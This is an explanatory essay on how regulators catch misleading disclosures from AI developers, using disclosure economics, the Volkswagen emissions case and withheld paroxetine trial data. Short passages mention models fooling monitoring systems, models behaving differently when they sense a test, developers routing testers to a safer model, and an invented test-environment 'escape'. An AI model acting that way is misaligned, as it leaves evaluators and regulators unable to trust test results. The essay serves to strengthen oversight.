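# How oversight bodies detect evasive or selectively truthful answers from AI developers

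## How a true answer can mislead a regulator

Companies that build advanced AI systems know far more about them than anyone outside does, a gap economists call an information asymmetry. Governments, courts and the public learn what a system can do, how it fails and what precautions surround it largely by asking the company that made it. Oversight bodies are the institutions that ask on other people's behalf: regulators, prosecutors, courts, parliaments, and outside evaluators who test AI systems. A developer wants to launch products, raise money and avoid fines, while an oversight body wants to know whether the product is dangerous.

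Lying is risky for a developer because an investigator can prove the lie with one contrary document. But a developer can also mislead without lying, either by giving an evasive answer, which does not settle the question, or by giving a selectively truthful one, in which every statement is true but the missing facts would change the conclusion. Economists have studied selectively truthful answers since the early 1980s, mostly in the context of salesmen and share prices, and their results show fairly exactly when silence reveals that a company is hiding something and when it misleads.

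### What only the developer sees

Anyone can question a released AI model and study its replies, but almost everything that happened before the release stays inside the company. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the information governments would need from developers, which is also information that outsiders lack. The list covers current and upcoming training runs, including their data, computing power and objectives. It also covers the results of internal safety tests, evidence of dangerous abilities such as deception or hacking, cases where a company's safety procedures failed or its staff never adopted them, and incidents, including near misses that harmed nobody. The public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when the paper was written, but they covered only tangible harm from systems already in use, so a near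 miss inside a company would not appear there.

Developers use some of their most capable models internally long before customers see them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) studies models that do privileged work for their developers, such as writing research code, generating training data or testing other models. Outsiders mostly cannot tell whether such a model runs unsupervised for seconds or for days, what share of its changes to the training process a human expert reviews, or whether anyone has tried to make it fool the systems that monitor it. They could answer many such questions using training records (the data, code, logs and saved versions that show how a model was made), but the developer keeps those records on its own machines.

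Kolt and colleagues point out that aviation regulators may conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology. In AI, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), safety is verified largely by the companies themselves or by evaluators contracted to test the finished product. An oversight body therefore usually starts from the developer's own account.

### Six kinds of misleading answer

The examples in the table are invented, and in each one the developer's statement is true. The last column gives an innocent reason for making the same statement.

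| Type | Invented example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Four outside evaluators rated the model low-risk." A fifth rated it high-risk. | The employee who answered had never heard of the fifth evaluator. |
| Narrow reading of the question | Did the model ever "escape" its test environment? "No." It left through a connection that staff had forgotten to close. | Engineers honestly disagree about what counts as an escape. |
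| Favourable choice of test | "The model failed all 100 hacking tasks." Staff ran it without the software tools that customers will give it. | The standard version of the test has no tools. |
| Delay | The developer reports a March failure in November, after a newer model has replaced the one that failed. | Engineers needed months to work out what had happened. |
| "We have no such record" | The developer truthfully says that it keeps no log of near misses. Its engineers describe them in chat messages. | Nobody thought of chat messages as records. |
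| Redaction (removing material from a document before others see it) | The developer publishes a safety report with the failure rate blacked out as a trade secret. | The figure would show attackers which method works best. |

Innocent explanations are common enough that an investigator has to consider them. A firm that cannot produce a record, for example, may not be hiding anything. *Information About Data*, by Diamantis, Sun and Nithyanand, argues that privacy enforcement rests on the often false premise that firms know their own data practices. Knowledge stays in one department, nobody writes it down, or the written report makes no sense to the people who must answer the regulator. The paper is about privacy, but a fast-growing AI company running thousands of experiments has the same problem, probably worse.

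Narrow readings are just as hard to judge. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office, and the scope of that duty depends on how the term is defined. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and suggests that legal uncertainty may at least partly explain why. A missing report doesn't show whether a company was honestly unsure about the definition or used the uncertainty as an excuse.

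A developer may have reason to delay disclosing bad evidence until it is out of date. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) analyzes a sender with dated evidence and a receiver who wants to know something that changes over time. The sender releases bad evidence only once it is too old to lower the receiver's opinion of the present. A failure report about an AI model that the company has already retired fits this pattern closely. By the time the report arrives, the regulator has lost its chance to act on the model that failed.

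Secrecy can be legitimate, and AI developers have better grounds for it than most. Charnock and colleagues accept that competitors would learn about a company's strategy from figures on how it divides its computing power, and that details of safeguards could help attackers, or a misbehaving model, get around them. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) is more critical of secrecy at companies that build or use automated decision systems. It argues that claims of trade secrecy, or of a risk that people will game the system, can shield conduct that harms the public. Because disclosure is how the public catches such conduct, it may be worth the harm it causes even where the claims have merit.

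### Why silence should give a company away

An old argument holds that true but vague answers should not mislead. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller offering a closed box that can hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and the buyer knows that the seller knows. The seller may not lie but may be vague. Suppose the label reads "at least six apples". If the box held seven, the seller could have written "at least seven" and charged more, so the buyer concludes that it holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty.

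The buyer assumes the worst that a vague statement could truthfully mean, so a seller who foresees this has no reason to be vague. The seller with the fullest box reveals how many items it holds to avoid looking average, then the seller with the next fullest does the same, and so on down to the empty box. Economists call this unraveling. It doesn't require competition, since Grossman derived it for a single seller whose customers will never deal with that seller again. If unraveling always occurred, a duty to disclose would add nothing to a law against lying.

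Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, one of his examples being a regulated firm facing a regulator. The interested party holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them, but cannot falsify them. If the decision-maker can detect that something is missing, they should respond with extreme scepticism, and the interested party's best reply is then to disclose everything.

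Milgrom also analysed a case where the decision-maker can take in only a limited number of results, say five out of fifty. In equilibrium, the interested party reports the five most favourable. The decision-maker knows this and assumes that the other forty-five are no better than the worst of the five. This assumption keeps the decision-maker from being fooled on average, but the details of the other forty-five results remain unknown. The reader of a safety report that presents a handful of test scores from a much larger set is in the same position.

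The prediction of full disclosure did not hold in the laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021). People with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the people on the receiving end were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback on their mistakes. Company filings offer weaker evidence of selective disclosure. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 filings about AI in which US companies announced significant events, and classed around two-thirds as overwhelmingly positive, but companies may simply have had more good news than bad. Firms also sometimes volunteer bad news. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) found a substantial number of negative surprises among the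 earnings forecasts that managers chose to publish.

Gullible readers explain part of the failure. The larger part would remain even if every regulator reasoned perfectly.

### When the evidence may not exist

A regulator often does not know whether the developer ran the test, whereas the buyer of apples knows that the seller has counted them. Milgrom wrote that his result assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that without this assumption, a company with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news, because a company with nothing to report cannot prove that it has nothing.

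A small example shows how much this lets a developer hide. In it, a model's safety is a number between 0 and 1. The regulator initially considers every value equally likely, so its best guess is 0.5. With probability $q$, the developer has run a test that measures the number exactly; otherwise, it has no result. The developer wants the regulator's estimate to be as high as possible. It can show a result if it has one, or stay silent, but it cannot fake one.

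When a developer stays silent, the regulator estimates its result to be $t$. The developer therefore does better by showing a result above $t$ and hiding one below it. This makes $t$ the cut-off for disclosure as well, and we still have to find the value of $t$ that makes the regulator's estimate correct on average.

Silence has two sources. Some developers have no result. They make up $1-q$ of all developers, and their average safety is 0.5. Others have a result below $t$ and hide it. They make up $qt$ of all developers, and their average safety is $t/2$, halfway between 0 and the cut-off. The regulator's estimate is the average over both groups, each counted in proportion to its size:

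$$t = \frac{(1-q)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + qt\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-q) + qt}$$

Multiplying both sides by the denominator, doubling and collecting terms gives

$$qt^2 + 2(1-q)t - (1-q) = 0.$$

The positive solution is $t = (\sqrt{1-q} - (1-q))/q$. It becomes simpler with $s$ written for $\sqrt{1-q}$. Then $1-q$ is $s^2$, and $q$ is $1-s^2$, which equals $(1-s)(1+s)$. The factor $1-s$ cancels, and

$$t = \frac{s(1-s)}{(1-s)(1+s)} = \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

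The general condition behind this comes from *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988). Bertomeu and colleagues restate it in a form that gives the same $t$ when disclosure costs nothing. In the model, a developer says nothing with probability $s$, and the share of silent developers that are hiding something is $1-s$.

| Chance that the developer holds evidence ($q$) | It hides every result below ($t$) | Chance of silence | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
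|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When half of developers have run the test ($q = 0.5$), a developer can hide the worst 41% of possible results even from a regulator that reasons without error. The regulator assigns every silent developer a safety of 0.41, which is the correct average for the group but wrong for nearly every developer in it. This overrates developers hiding bad results, whose true average is 0.21, and underrates those that never ran the test.

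As $q$ rises, the hidden range shrinks to worse results and silence becomes more incriminating, but the improvement is slow because of the square root. Raising $q$ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the share of developers without evidence by a factor of ten, yet the bottom 9% of results still stay hidden. Raising $q$ only partway can even make hiding more common, because more testing at first gives more developers something to hide. The share of all developers that hide a result rises from 21% at $q = 0.5$ to a peak of 25% at $q = 0.75$, then falls.

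A legitimate need for secrecy has a similar effect. Suppose the regulator is certain that the developer holds a result ($q = 1$), but the developer would lose trade secrets worth $c$ by showing it. If the developer stays silent, the regulator now estimates the result at $t/2$. A developer whose result is at the cut-off $t$ is indifferent when $t - c = t/2$, so $t = 2c$, and a loss of one tenth of the scale leads developers to withhold the bottom fifth of results. The remedy is to reduce the loss. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing high-level summaries, giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties in confidence, and allowing a short delay before some facts become public. They concede that confidential channels cannot remove the risk that the regulator will dislike what it reads, but no oversight body should want to remove that risk.

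### Duties to test and to keep records

The example shows that a regulator gains by raising $q$. A duty to run a particular test makes it likely that a result exists, and a duty to keep records makes it likely that the result still exists when someone asks for it. Under both duties, a developer can no longer answer "we have no such record" without admitting that it broke a rule.

A duty to disclose whatever the company knows is weaker and can backfire. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) models a firm that first decides how much to invest in learning about its product and then what to report. In the model, stricter enforcement reduced selective reporting but also discouraged the firm from investigating, which in the example means a lower $q$. A developer that expects to have to disclose every alarming result can avoid doing so by not running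 tests that might produce one.

Companies also choose which test to run, and *Test Design* treats that choice and the choice to disclose as one decision. A start-up seeking funding, for example, can test a minimal prototype, which will very probably produce a result but may reveal little. A testing duty that leaves the design to the developer therefore encourages easy tests. Observing every test is not always better, however. The economist Herresthal compared private safety testing, with optional disclosure, to testing in full view. She found that private testing can leave both the tester and the decision-maker better off when their interests conflict strongly enough, but leaves the decision-maker worse off when the conflict is milder.

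Real companies have used a wider range of methods than the models contain. Ezell and Bucknall (2025), in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, drew on the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to sort them into four categories:

- information generation, or influence over what research anyone does and how;
- information visibility, or control over who sees the results, inside the company as well as outside;
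- perceived credibility, or efforts to shape how far people trust evidence of risk;
- acknowledgment, or avoiding any recognition that a risk exists.

Dye's argument is about whether outsiders can see that a company has information, and Dahm and colleagues add the question of whether the company generates it at all. Neither covers a company that discloses a bad result and then persuades everyone to doubt it, or one whose managers arrange never to be told explicitly. Several of the seven policy options that Ezell and Bucknall discuss still apply to the example. Mandatory experiments raise $q$, limits on confidentiality narrow the grounds for silence, and whistleblower protection raises the chance that silence fails. Their option of expanding legal privileges seems odd here, since a privilege usually helps a company withhold information. Presumably the reason for it is that people investigate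 more freely when the findings cannot be used against them.

### Penalties and the chance of being caught

So far a developer that hides a result has run no risk. Suppose instead that the oversight body discovers the concealment with probability $d$ and then imposes a penalty $F$, and that hiding is worth $G$ to the developer. Hiding stops paying when

$$d \times F > G.$$

Suppose hiding a test result lets a company launch on time, and the launch is worth $100 million. To deter the company, the penalty must exceed $2 billion if the chance of discovery, $d$, is one in twenty, but only $200 million if it is one in two. Few regulators can impose the larger penalty, so their main practical option is to raise $d$.

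In *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, Dye (2015) built this condition into his earlier model, with damages set as a multiple of what the buyer overpaid. Below the critical level, higher damages lead the seller to disclose less in a wide range of cases. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset sold without disclosure, and the higher price makes silence more attractive. A fine that goes to the state should not have this side effect, since it doesn't compensate buyers. Dye also notes that investors in securities cases typically recover far less than they lost. A company that keeps most of the gain after it is caught has no financial reason to disclose, however good detection is.

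Under the simple condition, a bigger fine makes up for a smaller chance of discovery. Dahm and colleagues found that detection and punishment may instead be complements when the firm also decides how hard to look, so a large fine is more useful alongside good detection than in place of it.

### Accuracy checks and completeness checks

Whether an investigator detects a misleading answer depends on the evidence they start from. An accuracy check tests whether the information the developer supplied is true. For example, the investigator might rerun a reported test to confirm the score, or compare a quotation with the original document. A completeness check uses evidence gathered some other way to see whether the developer's answer leaves anything out. If a former employee describes three incidents, the investigator looks for all three in the incident list the company handed over.

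Every example in the table of misleading answers would pass an accuracy check. Four evaluators did rate the model low-risk, and the model did fail all 100 tasks. Accuracy checks still matter because they enforce the no-lying rule that Grossman's and Milgrom's results depend on. But they cannot verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which only a completeness check can test. The software that let Volkswagen's diesel cars pass laboratory tests and the drug trials whose results manufacturers never published were both problems of incomplete disclosure.

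A completeness check needs a source that the developer does not control, such as a whistleblower, a customer, another company's computer logs, or a test that the oversight body runs itself. Where no such source exists, an investigator can draw a random sample from the developer's full archive rather than accept the developer's selection, though a small sample easily misses a rare event. The timing of a disclosure can also suggest that a developer was withholding information. In Jung and Kwon's model, outsiders learn some bad news independently, and managers then release information showing that matters are less bad than people feared, which reveals that they had it all along. Similarly, if an AI developer answers a damaging outside study within days by releasing a milder internal result dated months earlier, the regulator learns that the developer had been holding that result and can use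 this to update its estimate of $q$.

A developer's omission is much easier to catch when there is evidence outside the company. If a model breaks into another company's computers, it leaves traces on machines its developer does not own, but if it does badly on an internal test, the only traces are on the developer's own machines.

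## Volkswagen's diesel cars, 2013 to 2015

From 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States that met the legal limit on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road. Nitrogen oxides (NOx) are exhaust gases that contribute to smog, and diesel engines produce more of them than petrol engines. The laboratory figures were accurate, so repeating the official test only confirmed them. University researchers found the difference between laboratory and road emissions by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen then spent more than a year explaining it away to two regulators, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB).

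### How the software recognised a test

A manufacturer needs an EPA certificate to sell a car in the United States, and a second one from CARB to sell it in California. The application includes emission results from the federal test, in which a driver runs the car on a dynamometer (a set of rollers) and follows a published pattern of speeds called a drive cycle. The manufacturer must also list every piece of hardware or software that changes how the emission controls work, and justify any that weakens them. Any that weakens them in normal driving without a permitted reason is legally a defeat device, and the EPA will not certify a car that has one.

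In the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen later admitted how its device originated. In 2006 its engineers were designing a 2.0-litre diesel engine for the American market, and their supervisors realised that it could not meet the stricter NOx limits and still attract enough buyers. The engineers borrowed an idea from software at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. One emailed colleagues to warn that the Audi function was "pure" cycle-beating and that they could not use it in that form. At a meeting that November, a supervisor approved the device anyway and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

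Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure, according to the EPA description reported in *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016). When the readings matched the official test, the emission controls worked fully. At all other times, the software ran the engine in a mode with much weaker controls.

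Volkswagen added the steering wheel to this list only after parts began to fail in customers' cars in 2012. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving cars in test mode on the road, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it was designed for. They changed the software so that a car started in street mode and switched only when it detected a test. Steering helped the software detect tests because nobody turns the wheel on rollers. Volkswagen put the new version into new cars, and into older ones through an update that employees described to regulators and customers as an improvement.

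Audi's 3.0-litre engine used a different trick, a timer that ended the low-emission mode once the standard test would have finished. The engine cleaned its exhaust with a urea solution, and injecting less of it on the road allowed a smaller tank, a bigger boot and less frequent servicing.

Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, reports that routine testing after sale did not indicate a problem, whether done by manufacturers or by the EPA. Manufacturers test used cars themselves under an EPA programme, and the EPA tests a few dozen more vehicles a year in its own laboratory, choosing some at random and others because of complaints or odd data. Testing more cars on the same cycle would have done little to help, because the software recognised the cycle and every car would have switched modes. The European Union relied more on government testing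 before sale and did not catch Volkswagen either, so the American reliance on companies testing themselves does not by itself explain the failure.

### Three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, paid for the decisive study but was not looking for cheating. It knew that European diesels emitted far more NOx on the road than in tests. According to Thiruvengadam, in *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga*, the ICCT wanted to test diesels sold in America to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. His team at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

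For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three cars with a portable emissions measurement system and drove them over five routes: a Los Angeles motorway, the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a hill road up to Mount Baldy. They also tested two of the cars on rollers at CARB's laboratory in El Monte, California. They labelled the cars A, B and C in their report, but Thiruvengadam's slides give the models. The legal limit for all three was 0.0435 grams of NOx per kilometre.

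| Car | Laboratory result | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta (A) | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat (B) | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 (C) | Not one of the two cars on the rollers | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the hill route |

By these figures the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as on the rollers. The team had already checked some ordinary explanations. A scan of each car's computer showed no faults. Cold engines emit more, but the official test includes a cold start and the road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered the road results.

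The researchers also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches under cruise control at about 120 km/h, so the emission controls evidently could work outside a laboratory.

Thompson and colleagues warned that their results from three cars of different makes or technologies could not support conclusions about any others. Thiruvengadam later stressed that the team never found a defeat device and could not have identified one from so few cars. The team's measurements, made without Volkswagen's help, gave regulators a discrepancy that Volkswagen had to explain.

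### What Volkswagen told the regulators

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, two months before the final report. Oliver Schmidt, who ran the office that dealt with American regulators, wrote to a colleague on 2 April, "It should first be decided whether we are honest." An FBI agent, Dinsmore (2016), quotes the email in an affidavit in *Text of the criminal complaint charging Volkswagen engineer Oliver Schmidt with conspiracy*. On 20 May Schmidt sent the head of Volkswagen's American company an analysis of the risks, including EPA penalties of up to $37,500 a car on 500,000 to 600,000 cars, or roughly $20 billion. According to the analysis, changes to the engine settings could reduce emissions on the road but not bring the cars within the limits.

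A task force of engineers prepared replies to the regulators' questions, and supervisors decided to conceal the device while appearing to cooperate. On 1 October 2014, employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical issues accounted for the difference. CARB could not easily refute this with road data alone, because no two drives are the same.

In December 2014 Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall. It told the regulators that the high emissions came from a software problem, which the recall would correct. The company was now accepting the measurements but giving an innocent explanation for them. Schmidt's analysis from May suggests that at least some people at the company knew the repair would not be enough.

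According to a letter CARB sent Volkswagen on 18 September 2015, CARB began testing recalled cars on 6 May 2015 and found that the new software reduced emissions on the road only somewhat. This contradicted the claim that a recall would solve the problem. CARB then changed the laboratory test to repeat one phase of the standard cycle on the rollers, and NOx emissions rose as the run went on. Driving patterns could no longer explain the gap between laboratory and road emissions, since the car was following part of the official test. CARB gave Volkswagen these results on 8 July.

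By August the explanations had become too vague for further measurements to contradict. Schmidt met a CARB official in Traverse City, Michigan, on 5 August and spoke of "irregularities" and "abnormalities". Two days later he gave another CARB official similar technical excuses by telephone. When he pleaded guilty, he admitted knowing that Volkswagen employees had sent the EPA two fraudulent and misleading reports that August, according to the Department of Justice.

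The regulators also threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models, which the company could not sell without certificates. They could withhold certification simply because they remained unconvinced, without proving that anyone had cheated. Milgrom had recommended the same extreme scepticism towards a party that is clearly holding something back, and the regulators could be sure that Volkswagen was able to find out how its own engines worked. To impose a fine, they would have had to build a case first, and Volkswagen's staff had kept quiet even though they had known for over a year that fines might reach about $20 billion.

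Even after this threat, the managers did not tell the truth at once. In late July Schmidt and his colleagues prepared a slide on the possible outcomes of the coming meeting with CARB. It listed approval of the 2016 models as a good outcome and, if there was no explanation for the older engines, "Indictment?" as a possible bad one. On 18 August supervisors approved a script that still concealed the device, for use at another meeting the next day. Dinsmore quotes a message from Schmidt saying that one engineer should stay away so that he would not have to lie consciously. That engineer attended anyway and, against instructions, told CARB that some of the cars treated their emissions differently on the test rollers than on the road.

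On 3 September 2015 a supervisor formally admitted to both regulators that the cars had a defeat device, but gave the false impression that he had only just learned of it. Volkswagen disclosed that three generations of the engine had a second calibration intended only for certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

It is hard to say whether the engineer or the threat to withhold certificates contributed more to Volkswagen's admission. CARB's retests had ruled out every specific excuse, and Volkswagen's staff came to the meeting because they wanted to sell the 2016 models. But the script shows that senior staff still hoped to win approval with another false account, and they might have concealed the truth for longer if everyone had followed the script.

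Some employees also tried to destroy evidence. In late August a company lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was imminent and that they should check what they had. Several of them took this as advice to delete. About 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which Volkswagen later recovered. The deletions could not affect CARB's measurements, because CARB had made them itself. An oversight body that depends on internal records would do well to demand that they be preserved before its questions give anyone a reason to delete them.

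Volkswagen had to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of about $11 billion to compensate owners and reduce NOx pollution.

### An assurance that CARB did not test

A regulator gains little from withholding certificates if it then accepts an assurance, as CARB did with the 3.0-litre cars. On 27 January 2015 CARB told Volkswagen that it would not approve the 2016 models with this engine until Audi confirmed that they did not share the problem. On 24 March Audi employees falsely told CARB that the cars did not share it, and CARB approved them the next day.

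Less predictable testing exposed these cars. On 25 September 2015, a week after formally accusing Volkswagen over the 2.0-litre cars, the EPA told all manufacturers that it might require extra tests to look for defeat devices. These would be in addition to its usual confirmatory tests, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Keeping the standard cycle makes sense because regulators need a common test to compare cars. CARB also announced enhanced testing. The EPA then began testing every 2015 and 2016 light diesel model on the American market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (2016).

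CARB (2015) tested an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg on what it called non-traditional screening cycles. Both behaved like the cars in which Volkswagen had already admitted installing a defeat device, and the Touareg also failed the standard certification test. The EPA issued a second notice of violation on 2 November, less than six weeks after its letter to manufacturers.

Volkswagen answered the same day that it had installed no software in the 3.0-litre engines to change emissions "in a forbidden manner". The wording did not rule out software that Volkswagen considered permissible. On 19 November Audi admitted that the cars had at least three undisclosed emission-control functions. When the EPA pressed, Audi also admitted that one of them was a defeat device. In May 2016 it told CARB of further elements within two of the functions, and in July it conceded that parts of both met the definition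 of a defeat device. Persistent questioning drew out these admissions, but only after the regulators had their own test results to put to Audi.

### The mechanism in the code

Contag and colleagues later found the mechanism in the firmware, the software stored in a car's engine computer (*How They Did It*, 2017). Each official test sets how far a car should have travelled after any given number of seconds. The firmware stored an upper and a lower curve around that distance and treated the car as under test while it stayed between them. Repeating one phase of the cycle soon took the car outside the curves, which would explain why that method was so effective.

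The team wrote a program to search for such curves and ran it on about 900 versions of the firmware, covering eight years. It found a potential defeat device in more than 400 of them. The researchers also found a different kind of device in cars from Fiat Chrysler. They worked after Volkswagen's admission and had a good idea of what to look for, so an investigator in 2013 would have had a harder time. Still, by analyzing the code they could tell whether the controls responded to the test itself or to some condition that happened to accompany it, which they could not have learned from exhaust measurements.

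An AI model's weights do not contain readable rules of this kind, but the ordinary software around the model might, such as a rule that gives certain accounts a different version of the model.

### When the gap has an innocent cause

Higher emissions on the road than in the test do not prove that a manufacturer cheated. The BMW emitted about ten times the limit on the hill route, and nobody found a defeat device in it. The Jetta's emissions rose by 19% to 90% while it cleaned its soot filter, a normal part of a diesel's operation. American law lets manufacturers weaken emission controls to protect the engine from damage or to start it. The ICCT had found other makes that exceeded NOx standards in real use, but when Yacobucci wrote in September 2015, only Volkswagen had been accused of using defeat devices.

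The West Virginia measurements therefore justified questioning Volkswagen but were weak grounds for concluding that it had cheated. The case against the company grew stronger because CARB could test each specific explanation it offered. If driving patterns caused the gap, it should have disappeared when the cars were tested on rollers, and if faulty software caused it, the recall should have eliminated it.

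American disclosure rules also helped to separate innocent causes from guilty ones. A company's application had to list any function that weakened its emission controls, and the company could give a legitimate reason for it there. Leaving a function off the list broke the rules whatever the company's intentions, and Volkswagen admitted doing so for the 3.0-litre cars while still denying that they had a defeat device. Muncrief and colleagues found that the European Union banned defeat devices in almost the same words but had no comparable procedure for disclosing and reviewing such functions. Volkswagen's representatives told a British parliamentary committee that European rules did not require it to "declare software". They also argued that exhaust gas recirculation, the main means of limiting NOx in many European diesels, was not part of the emission control system. Such narrow readings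 are easier when an oversight body leaves its terms undefined.

AI developers will often have innocent explanations too. A model can do worse for customers than in its safety tests because customers phrase requests differently, give it other tools or use a later version. A model may also pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently without any engineer having planned it, which did not happen with the cars. The developer could then truthfully say that it had built no such feature, but its test results would be just as poor a guide to how the model behaves in use.

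CARB kept the same car and laboratory but changed the driving pattern that the software could recognise. An evaluator can likewise give a model the published questions, then new ones of equal difficulty, then the same tasks written the way a customer would write them. If the developer blames the customers' tools for a gap in results, the evaluator can remove the tools and see whether the gap closes.

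### Which AI systems outsiders can test

The West Virginia team needed no permission from Volkswagen, because anyone can buy, borrow or rent a car. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model whose weights the developer has published. A tester can download it and run it on their own computers as often as they like, and the developer cannot see the tests or alter that copy.

Outsiders can test most commercial AI models through ordinary paid accounts, but the models run on the developer's own computers, so the developer sees every question. Volkswagen's software had to infer from the steering wheel and speed that a car was being tested, whereas an AI company may know the tester's name. The company could send suspected testers to a more cautious model, and researchers have run experiments on how well an auditor can detect such a substitution. Testers can make special treatment harder by using several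 accounts that do not identify them, at different times.

Testing a released model also comes late. Volkswagen's cars had been on sale for about four years when the West Virginia team drove them. Many of the cars were still on the road when CARB ran its retests, but a developer can withdraw a hosted model within months, and then nobody outside the company can repeat a disputed test. A regulator could require the developer to keep old versions available for retesting.

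The road tests also depended on an agreed unit and a legal limit, which let Thompson and colleagues report that a car emitted 35 times the permitted amount. Many dangerous abilities of AI models have no such limit, so an outsider may have to compare the model with the developer's own published claims, which are sometimes too vague to contradict. A regulator that cannot delay an AI release can test models as CARB tested cars, but it lacks the threat that made Volkswagen offer another explanation.

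Outsiders cannot test a model this way if the developer uses it only internally, because they cannot get access to it. Similarly, if Volkswagen had kept its diesels on a private track, the West Virginia study could not have included them, and regulators would have had only the company's laboratory results, which were all passes.

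## Withheld drug trial data: paroxetine, antidepressants and Tamiflu

Few people can repeat a drug trial the way anyone could rent and test a Volkswagen, because a trial takes hundreds of patients and often several years. Doctors mostly know a trial through the medical journal article that its sponsor helps to publish. In three disputes over missing results, researchers compared these articles with documents that companies had written for other readers. They used the trial's plan for the antidepressant paroxetine and the American regulator's files for a dozen antidepressants, and they wanted the manufacturer's full study reports for the influenza drug Tamiflu.

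### Study 329 and its changing outcomes

Between 1994 and 1997 the drug company SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), enrolled 275 depressed adolescents in a trial called Study 329. For eight weeks, 93 took paroxetine (sold as Paxil or Seroxat), 95 took an older drug, imipramine, and 87 took a placebo. In October 1997 the company broke the blind, meaning it learned which patients had taken which treatment.

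A trial's protocol is a plan, written in advance, that fixes what the researchers will measure and how they will analyse it. The protocol of Study 329 had two primary outcomes, which would determine whether the trial succeeded. Both used the Hamilton scale, which rates depression from 0 to 52. One was the average fall in score, and the other was the share of patients who "responded" by at least halving their score or reaching 8 or less. The protocol also had six secondary outcomes. In *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008) compared these eight outcomes with the eight in the 2001 article by the psychiatrist Martin Keller and his co-authors.

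The p-value in the table is the chance that, if paroxetine had no effect, the trial would still show a gap between drug and placebo at least as large as the one observed. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is about 0.05 or below.

| Outcome | In the protocol | In the 2001 article | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in Hamilton score (primary) | Yes | Yes | 0.13 |
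| Response (primary) | Yes | Yes | 0.11 |
| Depression section of a diagnostic interview | Yes | Yes | 0.07 |
| Average rating of overall improvement | Yes | Yes | 0.09 |
| Everyday functioning | Yes | No | 0.15 |
| Self-perception | Yes | No | 0.54 |
| Effect of illness on daily life | Yes | No | 0.46 |
| Relapse | Yes | No | 0.24 |
| Hamilton score of 8 or less | No | Yes | 0.02 |
| Hamilton question on depressed mood | No | Yes | 0.001 |
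| Interview question on depressed mood | No | Yes | 0.05 |
| One of the two best improvement ratings | No | Yes | 0.02 |

None of the eight planned outcomes reached statistical significance. The article dropped four of them and added four that were significant. Each added outcome was a single question or a cut-off taken from a scale that was not significant as a whole.

The company and its investigators tried at least 19 extra outcomes, so 4 of 27 succeeded. If a drug did nothing and the 27 outcomes were independent, there would still be a 75% chance of at least one significant result, and an average of 1.35. Four is more than that, but the outcomes overlapped heavily and would tend to succeed or fail together, so the count doesn't show whether paroxetine had a small real effect. A reader who sees only eight outcomes can't do this calculation.

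Keller and colleagues wrote that they had declared their outcomes in advance. The company's internal report likewise mentions an analysis plan from about two months before the company broke the blind. GSK never produced the plan, although researchers asked for it repeatedly. The earliest document in which Jureidini and colleagues found the interview question on depressed mood mentioned as an outcome dates from at least eight months after the company broke the blind.

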